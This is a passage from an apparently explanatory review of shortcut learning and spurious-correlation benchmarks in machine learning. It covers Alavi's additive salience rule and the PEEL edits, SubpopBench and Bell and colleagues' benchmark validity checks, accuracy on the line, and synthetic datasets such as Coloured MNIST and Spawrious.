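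Covering every shortcut isn't always necessary. The model classifies every group correctly once the core feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts, so covering the most salient shortcuts first takes the fewest edits.

The formula for salience accounts for a cue's reliability but not its availability, which Hermann and colleagues found also matters in nonlinear networks. Alavi also analyses noiseless training data, in which the core feature and every uncovered shortcut always agree with the label. The additive rule still holds in this case if salience is the square of a feature's size, so even a linear classifier favours larger features.

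### Four shortcuts, then eight

Alavi tested the rule in a single-author preprint. He discloses using AI tools to develop the theory, draft the proofs, design and run the experiments, and interpret the results. He says that he reviewed all of it and that a separate AI model checked the proofs.

In simulations that matched the model's assumptions, the rule correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in group accuracy. This result tests the algebra more than it tests how real networks behave. When only half of the training examples were edited, just 35% of the predicted declines occurred, because the classifier kept some weight on the covered shortcuts.

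A more demanding test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Alavi added four shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. A ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way to tell the animals apart reached 99.2% accuracy on new pictures with the same correlations, but 0.0% on the worst of the 16 groups. Covering all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures to 73.0%, about what the network could achieve from the animals alone.

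Partial coverage helped the worst group much less. When training covered every shortcut except the tint, worst-group accuracy was between 20% and 28%, depending on regularization. The formula gives a salience of about 1.0 to the core feature, the animal, which is right 73% of the time, and 2.94 to each shortcut, so even one uncovered shortcut can outweigh the animal.

Methods that use group labels did badly here: Group DRO scored 34.4% and DFR scored 43.6%. In a training set of 8,000 pictures, the expected number in which all four shortcuts disagree with the label is 0.05, so these methods had practically no examples of the hardest case.

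Alavi trained networks with each of the 16 combinations of covered shortcuts and recorded how each group's accuracy changed when he covered one more. About 72.5% of the changes were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those went in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where the newly covered shortcut had agreed with the label and one still uncovered disagreed with it.

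These networks also provide some evidence about whether substitution or lost support causes the side effect. For each picture, Alavi measured how much a shortcut had contributed to the network's answer, then subtracted that contribution, assuming nothing else in the network would change. The resulting predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual changes in accuracy. Lost support therefore seems to explain most of the side effect in this experiment, but the correlation is imperfect, so substitution may also contribute.

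Covering more shortcuts was predicted to have no effect on groups in which training had already covered every misleading one, but those groups lost 8.5 points. Most of the loss came when Alavi covered the last shortcut. He attributes the loss to animals that the network couldn't recognise and had been classifying correctly by using the remaining shortcuts.

He then added four more shortcuts but trained the network to ignore only the original four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups in which only the new shortcuts conflicted with the label. Of the 15 such groups, 11 got significantly worse and none got better. Training the network to ignore four shortcuts therefore did not make it ignore shortcuts in general.

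### Birds with a watermark

Waterbirds-2S is Alavi's version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut, a semi-transparent watermark that reads "© PHOTOSTOCK". In the training pictures, the background matches the label 95% of the time and the watermark matches it 90% of the time. Because he composed the pictures, he could show all 5,794 test birds with every combination of background and watermark. This makes the scores much more precise than those on UrbanCars.

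A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained by ERM had 91.9% accuracy when only the background was misleading, 97.3% when only the watermark was, and 66.5% when both were. Covering the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy when only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, or about 220 more birds misclassified. Covering the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but accuracy when only the background was misleading fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. Covering both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

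The side effects are much smaller here than on CIFAR, and a developer would probably accept them. The pretrained network recognises most of the birds without relying on a shortcut, so few of its correct answers depended on the other shortcut. In the linear model, a group is either entirely right or entirely wrong, but real groups contain both clear and unclear birds, so their accuracy changes by a few points. The linear model predicted the direction of these changes much better than their size. In 12 of 16 comparisons, accuracy changed consistently by at least one point, always in the predicted direction.

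The formula was less accurate about the strength of each shortcut. It gives saliences of 2.94 for the background and 2.20 for the watermark, but Alavi measured 4.4 and 2.6 in the network. A general tendency towards overconfident outputs could raise both numbers, but it wouldn't explain why the background exceeded the formula's value by more than the watermark did. We would expect that difference if backgrounds are also easier to learn.

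Another prediction failed when Alavi deliberately included edits that replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label. He had predicted that, with only the background covered, the network would tolerate up to 10% of such edits, but at 5%, worst-group accuracy had fallen from 93.4% to 63.4%. He had treated the two kinds of bird as equally common, although waterbirds make up only 21% of the pictures. Correcting for this lowers the predicted limit to 3%, which fits the results better, but he made the correction after seeing the results.

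### When software makes the edits

Alavi's procedure is called PEEL, for "Propose, Edit, Evaluate, Learn". In the version that looks for shortcuts automatically, AI models compare pictures that are difficult for the network with pictures it classifies confidently, and suggest differences in context, such as a sea background. An image editor then adds or removes each suggested feature. Edits that change the network's output more than irrelevant edits do become part of its training.

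The choice of editor greatly affected worst-group accuracy. For the exact-edits column, Alavi could change the background, watermark or object perfectly because the pictures are composites. The last column gives the best result from Group DRO, Just Train Twice and DFR, which he ran without tuning separately for each benchmark. The table includes two versions of Spawrious, a benchmark of dog pictures in which the location predicts the breed.

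| Benchmark | ERM | Exact edits | Generated edits | Best with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-2S | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | not possible | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | not possible | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | not possible | 46.5% | 44.1% |

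The generated edits almost never damaged the object, because the software protected it with a mask, but they often failed to change the shortcut. On the three composite benchmarks, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the true background. These figures are a lower bound on how often the edits worked, since some, such as adding a sailboat, weren't meant to replace the background. Still, the checker often passed edits that had not happened. In a trial on Waterbirds with handwritten instructions, it passed 92.5% of the edits, but only 53% of those had the intended kind of background.

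A developer using generated edits could therefore list the background as covered while most of the training pictures still have their original background type. The watermark on Waterbirds-2S was even harder to cover. In the first of three runs, the search didn't suggest the watermark, so no edit targeted it. In a separate trial, none of the three editors that Alavi compared could reliably add or remove a watermark.

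CelebA was harder because gender isn't a separate layer that an editor can swap. In one run, the search flagged the presence of a man as a possible shortcut. But a second check found that 11 of 33 such edits had changed the person's hair colour or identity, so the procedure discarded them. That left edits involving beards and sports stadiums. Training on these lowered worst-group accuracy to 35.0%, compared with 43.5% for the same retraining without edits. In the other two runs, no suggestion passed the checks, and the procedure returned the original network.

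Before running these experiments, Alavi fixed a list of words that would count as naming the right shortcut. The search succeeded on two of five datasets under the strict version of this rule, and on four when plurals were also accepted.

He also tried training a network to generate edits without suggestions from a language model. It mostly painted over the object, and CLIP, which was supposed to filter out such edits, accepted between 79% and 92% of the edits that altered the object. None of the network's edits replaced a whole background, and training on them improved worst-group accuracy by no more than random variation would.

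### What a test that varies one cue can miss

Alavi added all of the shortcuts in the CIFAR and Waterbirds-2S experiments, independently of each other given the label. In ordinary photographs, shortcuts overlap and nobody has a complete list of them, so the numbers above don't indicate how large the side effects would be there. But the additive rule shows how a test of a single shortcut could mislead.

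A test that changes one cue at a time may find no shortcuts. In the worked example with nothing covered, the classifier is still right when only the background or only the watermark disagrees, but it fails when both do. Alavi had the same problem with the eight shortcuts on CIFAR. He randomised one at a time and counted how often the network's answer changed, and in three of five runs he found none, because the other seven kept the answer the same. Measuring the change in the network's margin, which can move without changing the answer, identified all eight.

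A test of one cue can also make an improvement look like a failure. Suppose nobody had noticed the watermark in Waterbirds-2S, so that it still matched the label in 90% of the test pictures. On birds with a misleading background, the ERM network would score about 89%, the weighted average of 91.9% when the watermark matches the label and 66.5% when it doesn't. Training that addressed the watermark would lower this score to about 86%, even though accuracy on the hardest pictures, where both cues mislead, had risen from 66.5% to 85.8%. If training addressed the background instead, the benchmark would not show the decline from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds with a misleading watermark, because it would have no separate group for them.

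Testing every combination of shortcuts avoids these problems, but each new shortcut doubles the number of combinations. If each shortcut can agree or disagree with the label, four shortcuts make 16 groups and eight make 256. Composite pictures can be made for every group, but a collection of ordinary photographs may contain no examples of the combination on which the network fails.

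## Do different benchmarks agree on which method is best?

Someone with a new dataset rarely has time to try every mitigation method and will probably choose one that did well on published benchmarks. This works only if methods that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The scores must also come from a common procedure, because scores from separate papers partly reflect differences in tuning.

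### Twenty methods under one procedure

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays, training more than 10,000 models in all. For every method, its benchmark, SubpopBench, tries 16 random combinations of settings, keeps the one with the best validation score, and retrains the model with those settings from three random starts.

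Yang and colleagues ran the comparison with group labels for both training and validation, with group labels for validation only, and with none. Without group labels in training, a method such as Group DRO treats each class as a group. Without them in validation, Yang and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on the worst class, which worked surprisingly well. On six datasets, using this rule to decide when to stop training gave worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points below the best possible stopping point, compared with 15.0 points below when using overall accuracy. This may partly explain why JTT lost more than 20 points without validation group labels, since Liu and colleagues had used average accuracy instead.

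The datasets also differ in what makes their small groups hard. Yang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to separate the causes:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

Here x_core stands for the core features and a for the attribute, such as the background. The middle factor is how much the attribute changes the label's probability, and the last is how common the label is. In the Waterbirds training set, 23% of the birds are waterbirds. Water backgrounds appear with 95% of waterbirds but only 26% of all birds, so if we ignore the bird itself, a water background multiplies the probability of a waterbird by about 3.7, to 85%.

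A spurious correlation affects the middle factor, and so does attribute imbalance, where one value of the attribute is rare in training. Class imbalance affects the last factor. Yang and colleagues add a fourth problem, attribute generalization, where the test includes a value that never occurs in training, such as snow behind a waterbird. They list which problems each dataset has:

| Dataset | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attribute |
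|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CelebA | yes | no | yes | no |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | yes | no | no | no |
| MultiNLI | no | yes | no | no |
| CivilComments | no | yes | yes | no |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays, by race and gender) | no | yes | yes | no |
| NICO++ (60 classes in six settings) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| ImageNetBG (nine broad ImageNet classes) | no | no | no | yes |

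Existing methods improved on ERM where the main problem was a spurious correlation or class imbalance. They helped little with attribute imbalance and often did worse than ERM on unseen attributes. The last result is plausible because reweighting can't give more influence to a group with no training examples.

Models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower worst-case precision, a drawback that can't be seen from worst-group accuracy alone. Precision is the share of a model's predictions for a label that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across labels.

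### How much the rankings disagree

Bell and colleagues used published SubpopBench scores to calculate how strongly the methods' worst-group accuracies correlate between each pair of datasets. The correlation was only mildly positive between Waterbirds and CelebA, and it was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++, meaning that methods that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. DFR, for example, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in published results from WILDS, another collection of benchmarks.

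The DFR reversal depends on which SubpopBench results one uses. Bell and colleagues took theirs from the detailed tables in the appendix. In the main results, for which no method had group labels, DFR was the best method on both datasets. These are some of the worst-group accuracies from those main results, with the variation over three runs:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
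| ERM | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 35.0 ± 4.1 |
| Group DRO | 73.1 ± 0.4 | 68.3 ± 0.9 | 64.1 ± 0.8 | 31.1 ± 0.9 |
| JTT | 71.2 ± 0.5 | 48.3 ± 1.5 | 65.1 ± 1.6 | 30.6 ± 2.3 |
| ReSample | 70.0 ± 1.0 | 74.1 ± 2.2 | 66.8 ± 0.5 | 30.6 ± 2.3 |
| DFR | 89.0 ± 0.2 | 73.7 ± 0.8 | 63.8 ± 0.0 | 38.0 ± 3.8 |

Across all 17 methods in the main results, the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ scores is 0.39, and the correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA scores is 0.30. Nearly all of this agreement comes from one method, DFR. Without it, the correlations fall to −0.12 and 0.02, so for the other 16 methods, a Waterbirds score is almost no help in predicting a CelebA score.

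Random variation explains some of the disagreement between benchmarks. With only 17 methods, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.39 runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. Differences between runs also account for roughly a quarter of the variance among methods on NICO++, but noise of that size would only reduce a perfect correlation with Waterbirds to about 0.8, so it can't be the whole explanation.

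The NICO++ scores may also depend on very few test pictures. The dataset has 360 combinations of class and setting, and a method's score is its accuracy on the worst one. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, Group DRO scored 33.33%, ReSample 35.56% and the best method 37.78%. These scores match 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 45, and 45 would be the total over three runs if the worst group had 15 test pictures. If so, the best method got two more answers right than Group DRO across the three runs.

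### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users take it to measure. Nobody has an independent measure of how well a method prevents shortcuts, so Bell and colleagues propose three indirect checks:

- ERM failure: ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of an ERM network's accuracy over the groups.
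- Discriminative power: different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over the methods.
- Convergent validity: a benchmark should agree with others that pose a similar problem, and agree less with those that don't.

Checking convergent validity requires some way to tell which benchmarks are similar. One candidate is the statistical association between attribute and label, but it leaves out how easily a network can learn each of them. Replacing every Waterbirds background with random noise would leave the group labels, and so the association, unchanged, though the network could no longer use the background. Bell and colleagues therefore compare two trained networks:

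$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{wg}}\mid X_{\text{wg}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{wg}}\mid X_{\text{wg}},M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

X_wg and Y_wg are the examples and labels in the worst test group. M_ERM is a network trained by ERM, and M_RW is the same kind of network trained with group reweighting. K is high when M_RW assigns much higher probability to the correct labels in that group than M_ERM does.

Suppose the worst group has three pictures. The ERM network gives their correct labels probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the reweighted network gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. The ratios are 6, 2.5 and 2, and their natural logarithms average 1.13, so reweighting made the correct label about three times as probable on a typical picture. The formula for K as written adds the logarithms, but the published values are too small to be sums over hundreds of pictures. If the values are averages, reweighting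 made the correct label about eleven times as probable on CelebA, where K is 2.39, and nearly four times as probable on Waterbirds, where K is 1.32. K is −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++, so reweighting made the correct labels less probable there.

K changed as intended when Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds. It rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or made them plain grey. K was almost the same when they used Group DRO instead of reweighting.

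They also built two datasets as checks, with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds, which has urban and rural backgrounds, also has a K of 1.32. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the attribute. A simple classifier trained on a pretrained network's features could distinguish animals from plants but did no better than chance on the continents. The correlation in Animals vs. Plants is as strong as in Waterbirds, but a network can hardly use it, and K is only 0.22.

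Bell and colleagues scored each benchmark's convergent validity by plotting its correlation with the other benchmarks against their difference in K. The score is how steeply the correlation falls as that difference grows.

| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
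| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. ImageNetBG has no background labels in SubpopBench, so its groups there are just its classes. Its failure may therefore reflect the SubpopBench version more than the original dataset.

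The case against MultiNLI is weaker than the table suggests. K depends on the type of network, and Bell and colleagues say elsewhere that its values for image and text networks aren't comparable. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark here, so MultiNLI's convergent validity must be based mostly on comparisons with image benchmarks. But Yang and colleagues independently support the case against MultiNLI, since they found no notable spurious correlation in it either.

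The paper also sets no fixed thresholds for validity. Bell and colleagues accept a discriminative power of 2.95 for MetaShift but not 2.16 for ImageNetBG. They count NICO++, whose disagreement with Waterbirds is the paper's opening example, as a valid benchmark and later use it to choose a method.

### What else can raise K

Reweighting groups also corrects for class imbalance. K can therefore be high because one label is rare, even if the attribute has little to do with the errors. The two sets of SubpopBench results allow a rough check. Without group labels, Group DRO balances only the classes. Its scores in that case come from Yang and colleagues, as do the ERM scores, and those with group labels come from Bell and colleagues:

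| Benchmark | K | ERM | Group DRO, classes only | Group DRO, group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 69.1% | 73.1% | 84.8% |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 57.6% | 68.3% | 87.2% |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 41.7% | 74.7% | 71.8% |

On Waterbirds, accounting for the classes gave about a quarter of the improvement, and the rest required knowing each image's background. On CheXpert, accounting for the classes gave all of it, and adding the patients' race and gender didn't help. The two benchmarks have almost the same K, but most of CheXpert's difficulty seems to come from class imbalance.

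Animals vs. Plants has the same class imbalance as Waterbirds but a low K, so imbalance doesn't always raise K by much. However, telling animals from plants is easy, and a network with high confidence in its predictions is less likely to default to the more common label.

### Choosing a method by the nearest K

Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset should calculate its K, find the valid benchmark with the nearest value, and use the method that won there. They compared this with two simpler rules. One picks the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which is Group DRO. The other averages only over valid benchmarks and picks ReSample, which draws from every group equally often. Worst-group accuracies were:

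| Dataset | Group DRO | ReSample | Winner on the nearest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% (from CheXpert) |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% (from Citybirds) |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% (from Waterbirds) |
| Coloured digits | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% (from Waterbirds) |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% (from coloured digits) |
| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% (from MetaShift) |
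| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% (from Citybirds) |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% (from NICO++) |

The nearest-benchmark rule gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++. Its margin was 1.1 points on Waterbirds and less than half a point on the other four. On MetaShift it lost to ReSample by 7.7 points. Averaged over the eight datasets, ReSample scored 72.3%, the nearest-benchmark rule 71.8% and Group DRO 71.5%. The comparison may slightly favour ReSample, because it was selected using an average that seems to include most of the datasets in the table.

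There are so few benchmarks that even the nearest one can have a very different K. MetaShift's K is 0.18, and the nearest valid benchmarks are the coloured digits at 0.80 and NICO++ at −0.47, which are 0.62 above it and 0.65 below it.

Even very similar benchmarks may disagree on the best method. Waterbirds and Citybirds use the same birds, group sizes and K. LISA scored highest on Waterbirds, but reweighting scored highest on Citybirds, where LISA was 2 points behind it and about 1 point behind Group DRO.

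The rule also takes more work than it saves. Calculating K requires group labels and a network trained with group reweighting. Anyone who has both can also try ReSample and Group DRO and compare them on the validation set. In Bell and colleagues' comparison, the methods that scored consistently well across benchmarks were ReSample, Group DRO, reweighting, and CRT, which retrains the last layer on balanced data.

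Bell and colleagues included Dollar Street as a more realistic case. It has photographs of household objects from around the world, sorted into 42 classes and grouped by geographic region. Earlier work had found that vision models do worse on objects from non-Western regions. All three rules scored within 0.6 points of each other, and K was low. Bell and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that methods designed for spurious correlations are the right remedy for the regional bias.

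If NICO++ and Dollar Street pose different problems from Waterbirds, all three can be valid benchmarks even though different methods do best on them, but an average over all three is hard to interpret.

### Accuracy on the line

Researchers who study domain generalization train a model on some sources of data, such as three camera locations, and test it on another. They usually find that the models with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training sources also do best on the new source, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". The usual definition, from Miller and colleagues (2021), is that for every model f,

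$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\right|\le\epsilon$$

ID (in-distribution) refers to the training sources and OOD (out-of-distribution) to the new one. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. When a is positive and ε is small, the models lie close to a rising line. A shortcut should raise accuracy on the training sources and lower it elsewhere, so some researchers took the rising line as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare.

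Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, blame the benchmarks instead. They argue that in most of these tests, the spurious correlations don't change enough in the new sources to harm models that rely on them. A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one sufficient condition for such harm: the non-causal correlations reverse in the new data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

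A spurious correlation can weaken in a new source and still be strong enough that a model relying on it does better. Suppose a bird's shape indicates the right label 90% of the time everywhere, while the background does so 95% of the time in the training sources. A model that follows the background is then 5 points more accurate on those sources than one that follows the shape. If the background is right 92% of the time in the new source, the background model is still more accurate. It does worse than the shape model only if that figure falls below 90%. In the Waterbirds test set the figure is 50%, so a model that follows the background does poorly there.

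Salaudeen and colleagues examined datasets from two standard collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most of the leading ones still show accuracy on the line. They call such datasets misspecified as tests of robustness to spurious correlations. *Spawrious* (2023) had made a similar criticism of FMoW, a WILDS dataset in which the mix of labels differs between African and other regions. FMoW's test images come from later years, but they don't reverse the link between region and label.

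According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Salaudeen and colleagues advise researchers to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line and to avoid averaging over datasets, since an average can hide the few that matter. A benchmark without accuracy on the line isn't necessarily a good one, because noisy scores could also obscure the pattern. A benchmark with it can still be useful to someone who expects the same kind of change in practice, and ordinary training may well be their best choice.

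### Failures that an overall score can hide

The pattern may also depend on which models and examples researchers include. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* reports cases where models that did better on the training distribution did worse on new data, and argues that earlier studies missed these cases because they examined a biased selection of models.

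Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such reversals within existing test sets. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, depending on the dataset, and recorded which test examples each one classified correctly. Their procedure, OODSelect, then searches for a subset s of a chosen size that minimizes

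$$\mathrm{corr}\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\right)$$

where the correlation is taken across models. On Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the correlation for the whole test location was 0.89. For a subset of 1,000 pictures it was −0.77, so models that did better on the training locations tended to do worse on these pictures. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the pictures left out included bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

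The table gives the largest subset for each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| Dataset | Full test set | Largest such subset |
|---|---|---|
| PACS (objects, tested on sketches) | 3,929 | 250 |
| VLCS (objects from four photograph collections) | 2,656 | 800 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 |

On the medical datasets, the share ranged from about a quarter to about three quarters.

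A search through thousands of examples might find a negative correlation by chance. To guard against this, the team chose the examples using one set of models and measured the correlation on other models. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets of the same size. It was near zero on the examples that models most often misclassified, so difficulty alone doesn't make the correlation negative.

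These checks don't establish that a shortcut causes better models to score worse on these subsets. If some test labels are wrong, a better model will disagree with them more often and appear to do worse. Wrong labels could explain the result on a subset as small as the 250 sketches in PACS, but are less likely to explain it on nearly half of CivilComments.

CivilComments also passes all three of Bell and colleagues' requirements. They score it by its worst group, while accuracy on the line appears when researchers average over the whole test set. Whether the dataset is a reasonable test of shortcut mitigation can therefore depend on how it is scored.

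## Can generated or simulated images test a wider range of shortcuts?

CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, and a score on NICO++ may depend on 15 pictures, because researchers using photographs are limited to those that exist. When a program generates the images, the designer can make enough for every group and choose how often a shortcut matches the label, how many shortcuts there are, and whether the classes are the same size.

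A program can also draw the same object twice with only one thing changed. *PUG* (2023), which introduces several sets of computer-rendered images, notes that the photographs in NICO++ don't allow this. Each photograph shows a different object against a different background, so when a model fails, it's unclear whether the object or the background caused the error. If a model recognises a rendered elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, the change of background must be the cause.

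### Coloured digits

The simplest suites start from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and add a cue to each image that indicates its label. Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin (2024), in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*, trained a small network on each of two such versions. In one, a version of Coloured MNIST, each of the ten digits had its own colour. In the other, a mark in the top left corner encoded the label. In training, each cue always matched the label. On digits without either cue, the network trained on colours got 21% right and the one trained on corner marks got 85%.

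The two cues were equally reliable, so the difference must come from how they appear in the picture. Colour covers the digit, which may make it harder to separate from the shape. Mitchell and colleagues' method trains a second network alongside the first and penalises it for being sensitive to the same parts of the picture. The method raised the two scores to 40% and 95%, but lowered the score on ordinary MNIST, which has no shortcut, by two points.

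These tests remove the cue, which is a milder challenge than making it misleading. When Pal and colleagues reversed most of the colours on their digits, a model trained in the ordinary way scored 0%.

Designers can vary the shortcut in other ways. Decoy-MNIST, which *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) uses, places a small patch in a randomly chosen corner. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces SpuCoMNIST, which lets researchers set how hard the shortcut is to learn and add label errors or image noise. Joshi and colleagues found that methods that infer groups had trouble with subtler shortcuts, and that robust optimization over groups was sensitive to even a small fraction of wrong labels. We might expect this sensitivity from Group DRO, since a wrongly labelled example keeps its group's loss high.

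Networks can also learn digits without pretraining. But when Joshi and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds from scratch, none of the methods they tried got above 51.9% on the worst group, where guessing would get 50%. With a pretrained network, the best method reached 92.7%. A good score on Waterbirds therefore depends heavily on pretraining.

### Dogs on another dog's background

*Spawrious* uses a text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion, to make realistic pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. It has about 152,000 pictures, with 3,168 for each combination of breed and background in a split. There are six splits, three with one-to-one correlations and three with many-to-many correlations. Each has two training sets and a test set. The table shows the hard split of each type:

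| Breed | One-to-one, usual training background | One-to-one, test | Many-to-many, first training set | Many-to-many, second training set | Many-to-many, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain | Beach | Snow | Desert or mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow | Beach | Snow | Desert or mountain |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Mountain | Desert | Beach or snow |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle | Mountain | Desert | Beach or snow |

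In the one-to-one split, each breed has its usual background in 97% of the pictures in one training set and 87% in the other. The rest show a beach, which is equally common for every breed. In the test set, each breed appears only on a background that usually went with another breed in training, so a classifier that relied only on the background would score 0%, while random guessing would score 25%.

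In the many-to-many split, the background narrows the answer to two breeds. A network has to use the dog's appearance to tell a bulldog from a dachshund, but it can use the background to tell either from a Labrador or a corgi. The test swaps the backgrounds between the two pairs. A network that used the background to choose the pair and the dog's appearance to choose within it would always choose the wrong pair and also score 0%.

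*Spawrious* offers no theoretical explanation for why some splits are harder. One possible reason is that the many-to-many training data contain no exceptions to the link between pairs of breeds and pairs of backgrounds. In the one-to-one split, about 8% of the training pictures show the beach, if the two training sets are the same size, and the network has to use the dog to classify those. The many-to-many link is also equally strong in both training sets, so a method that looks for correlations that change between them, such as invariant risk minimization (IRM), would not detect it.

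The team tested six methods with a pretrained ResNet-50. CORAL, CausIRL and MMD-AAE penalise differences between the features the network extracts from different sources of data. These are average accuracies on the test pictures:

| Method | One-to-one, easy | One-to-one, medium | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, medium | Many-to-many, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
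| Group DRO | 80.6% | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 61.0% | 60.9% |
| IRM | 75.5% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 76.2% | 67.8% | 60.9% |
| CORAL | 89.7% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| CausIRL | 89.3% | 78.6% | 80.4% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 68.9% |
| MMD-AAE | 78.8% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 59.4% | 54.4% |

All six scored 98% or 99% on new pictures that had the same correlations as the training data. ERM's mistakes depended on the background. In the hard one-to-one split, for example, it often mistook dachshunds on snow for Labradors.

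Many-to-many correlations weren't always harder, since ERM got its best score on the easy many-to-many split. The team chose the splits partly by how well ERM did on them, so "easy" and "hard" describe ERM's results more than what caused them. The medium one-to-one split also contains a different problem, because it tests corgis on snow, which appears in none of its training pictures.

The methods' ranking on the same images depended on the network. With the smaller ResNet-18, MMD-AAE was the best of the six, averaging 71.9% over the splits, but with ResNet-50 it averaged 70.2%, the same as ERM.

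Mitchell and colleagues later reported that their method's worst-group accuracy on the hard many-to-many split of Spawrious was 73.6% with ResNet-50 and 90.0% with a much larger vision transformer, whose lowest score on any split was 85.6%. They give no ERM result for the transformer, so its pretraining may account for much of the gain. They also chose settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, while the original experiments used accuracy on held-out training pictures. Differences in procedure also matter for ERM. With ResNet-18, their worst-group accuracy on this split was 54.9%, higher than even the average of 47.0% in the original results.

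### Shortcuts that networks learn slowly

Joshi and colleagues object that Spawrious has only one shortcut, which is easy to learn. In a companion paper, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), Joshi, Xue and colleagues changed how quickly a network could learn the shortcut while keeping everything else in the pictures the same.

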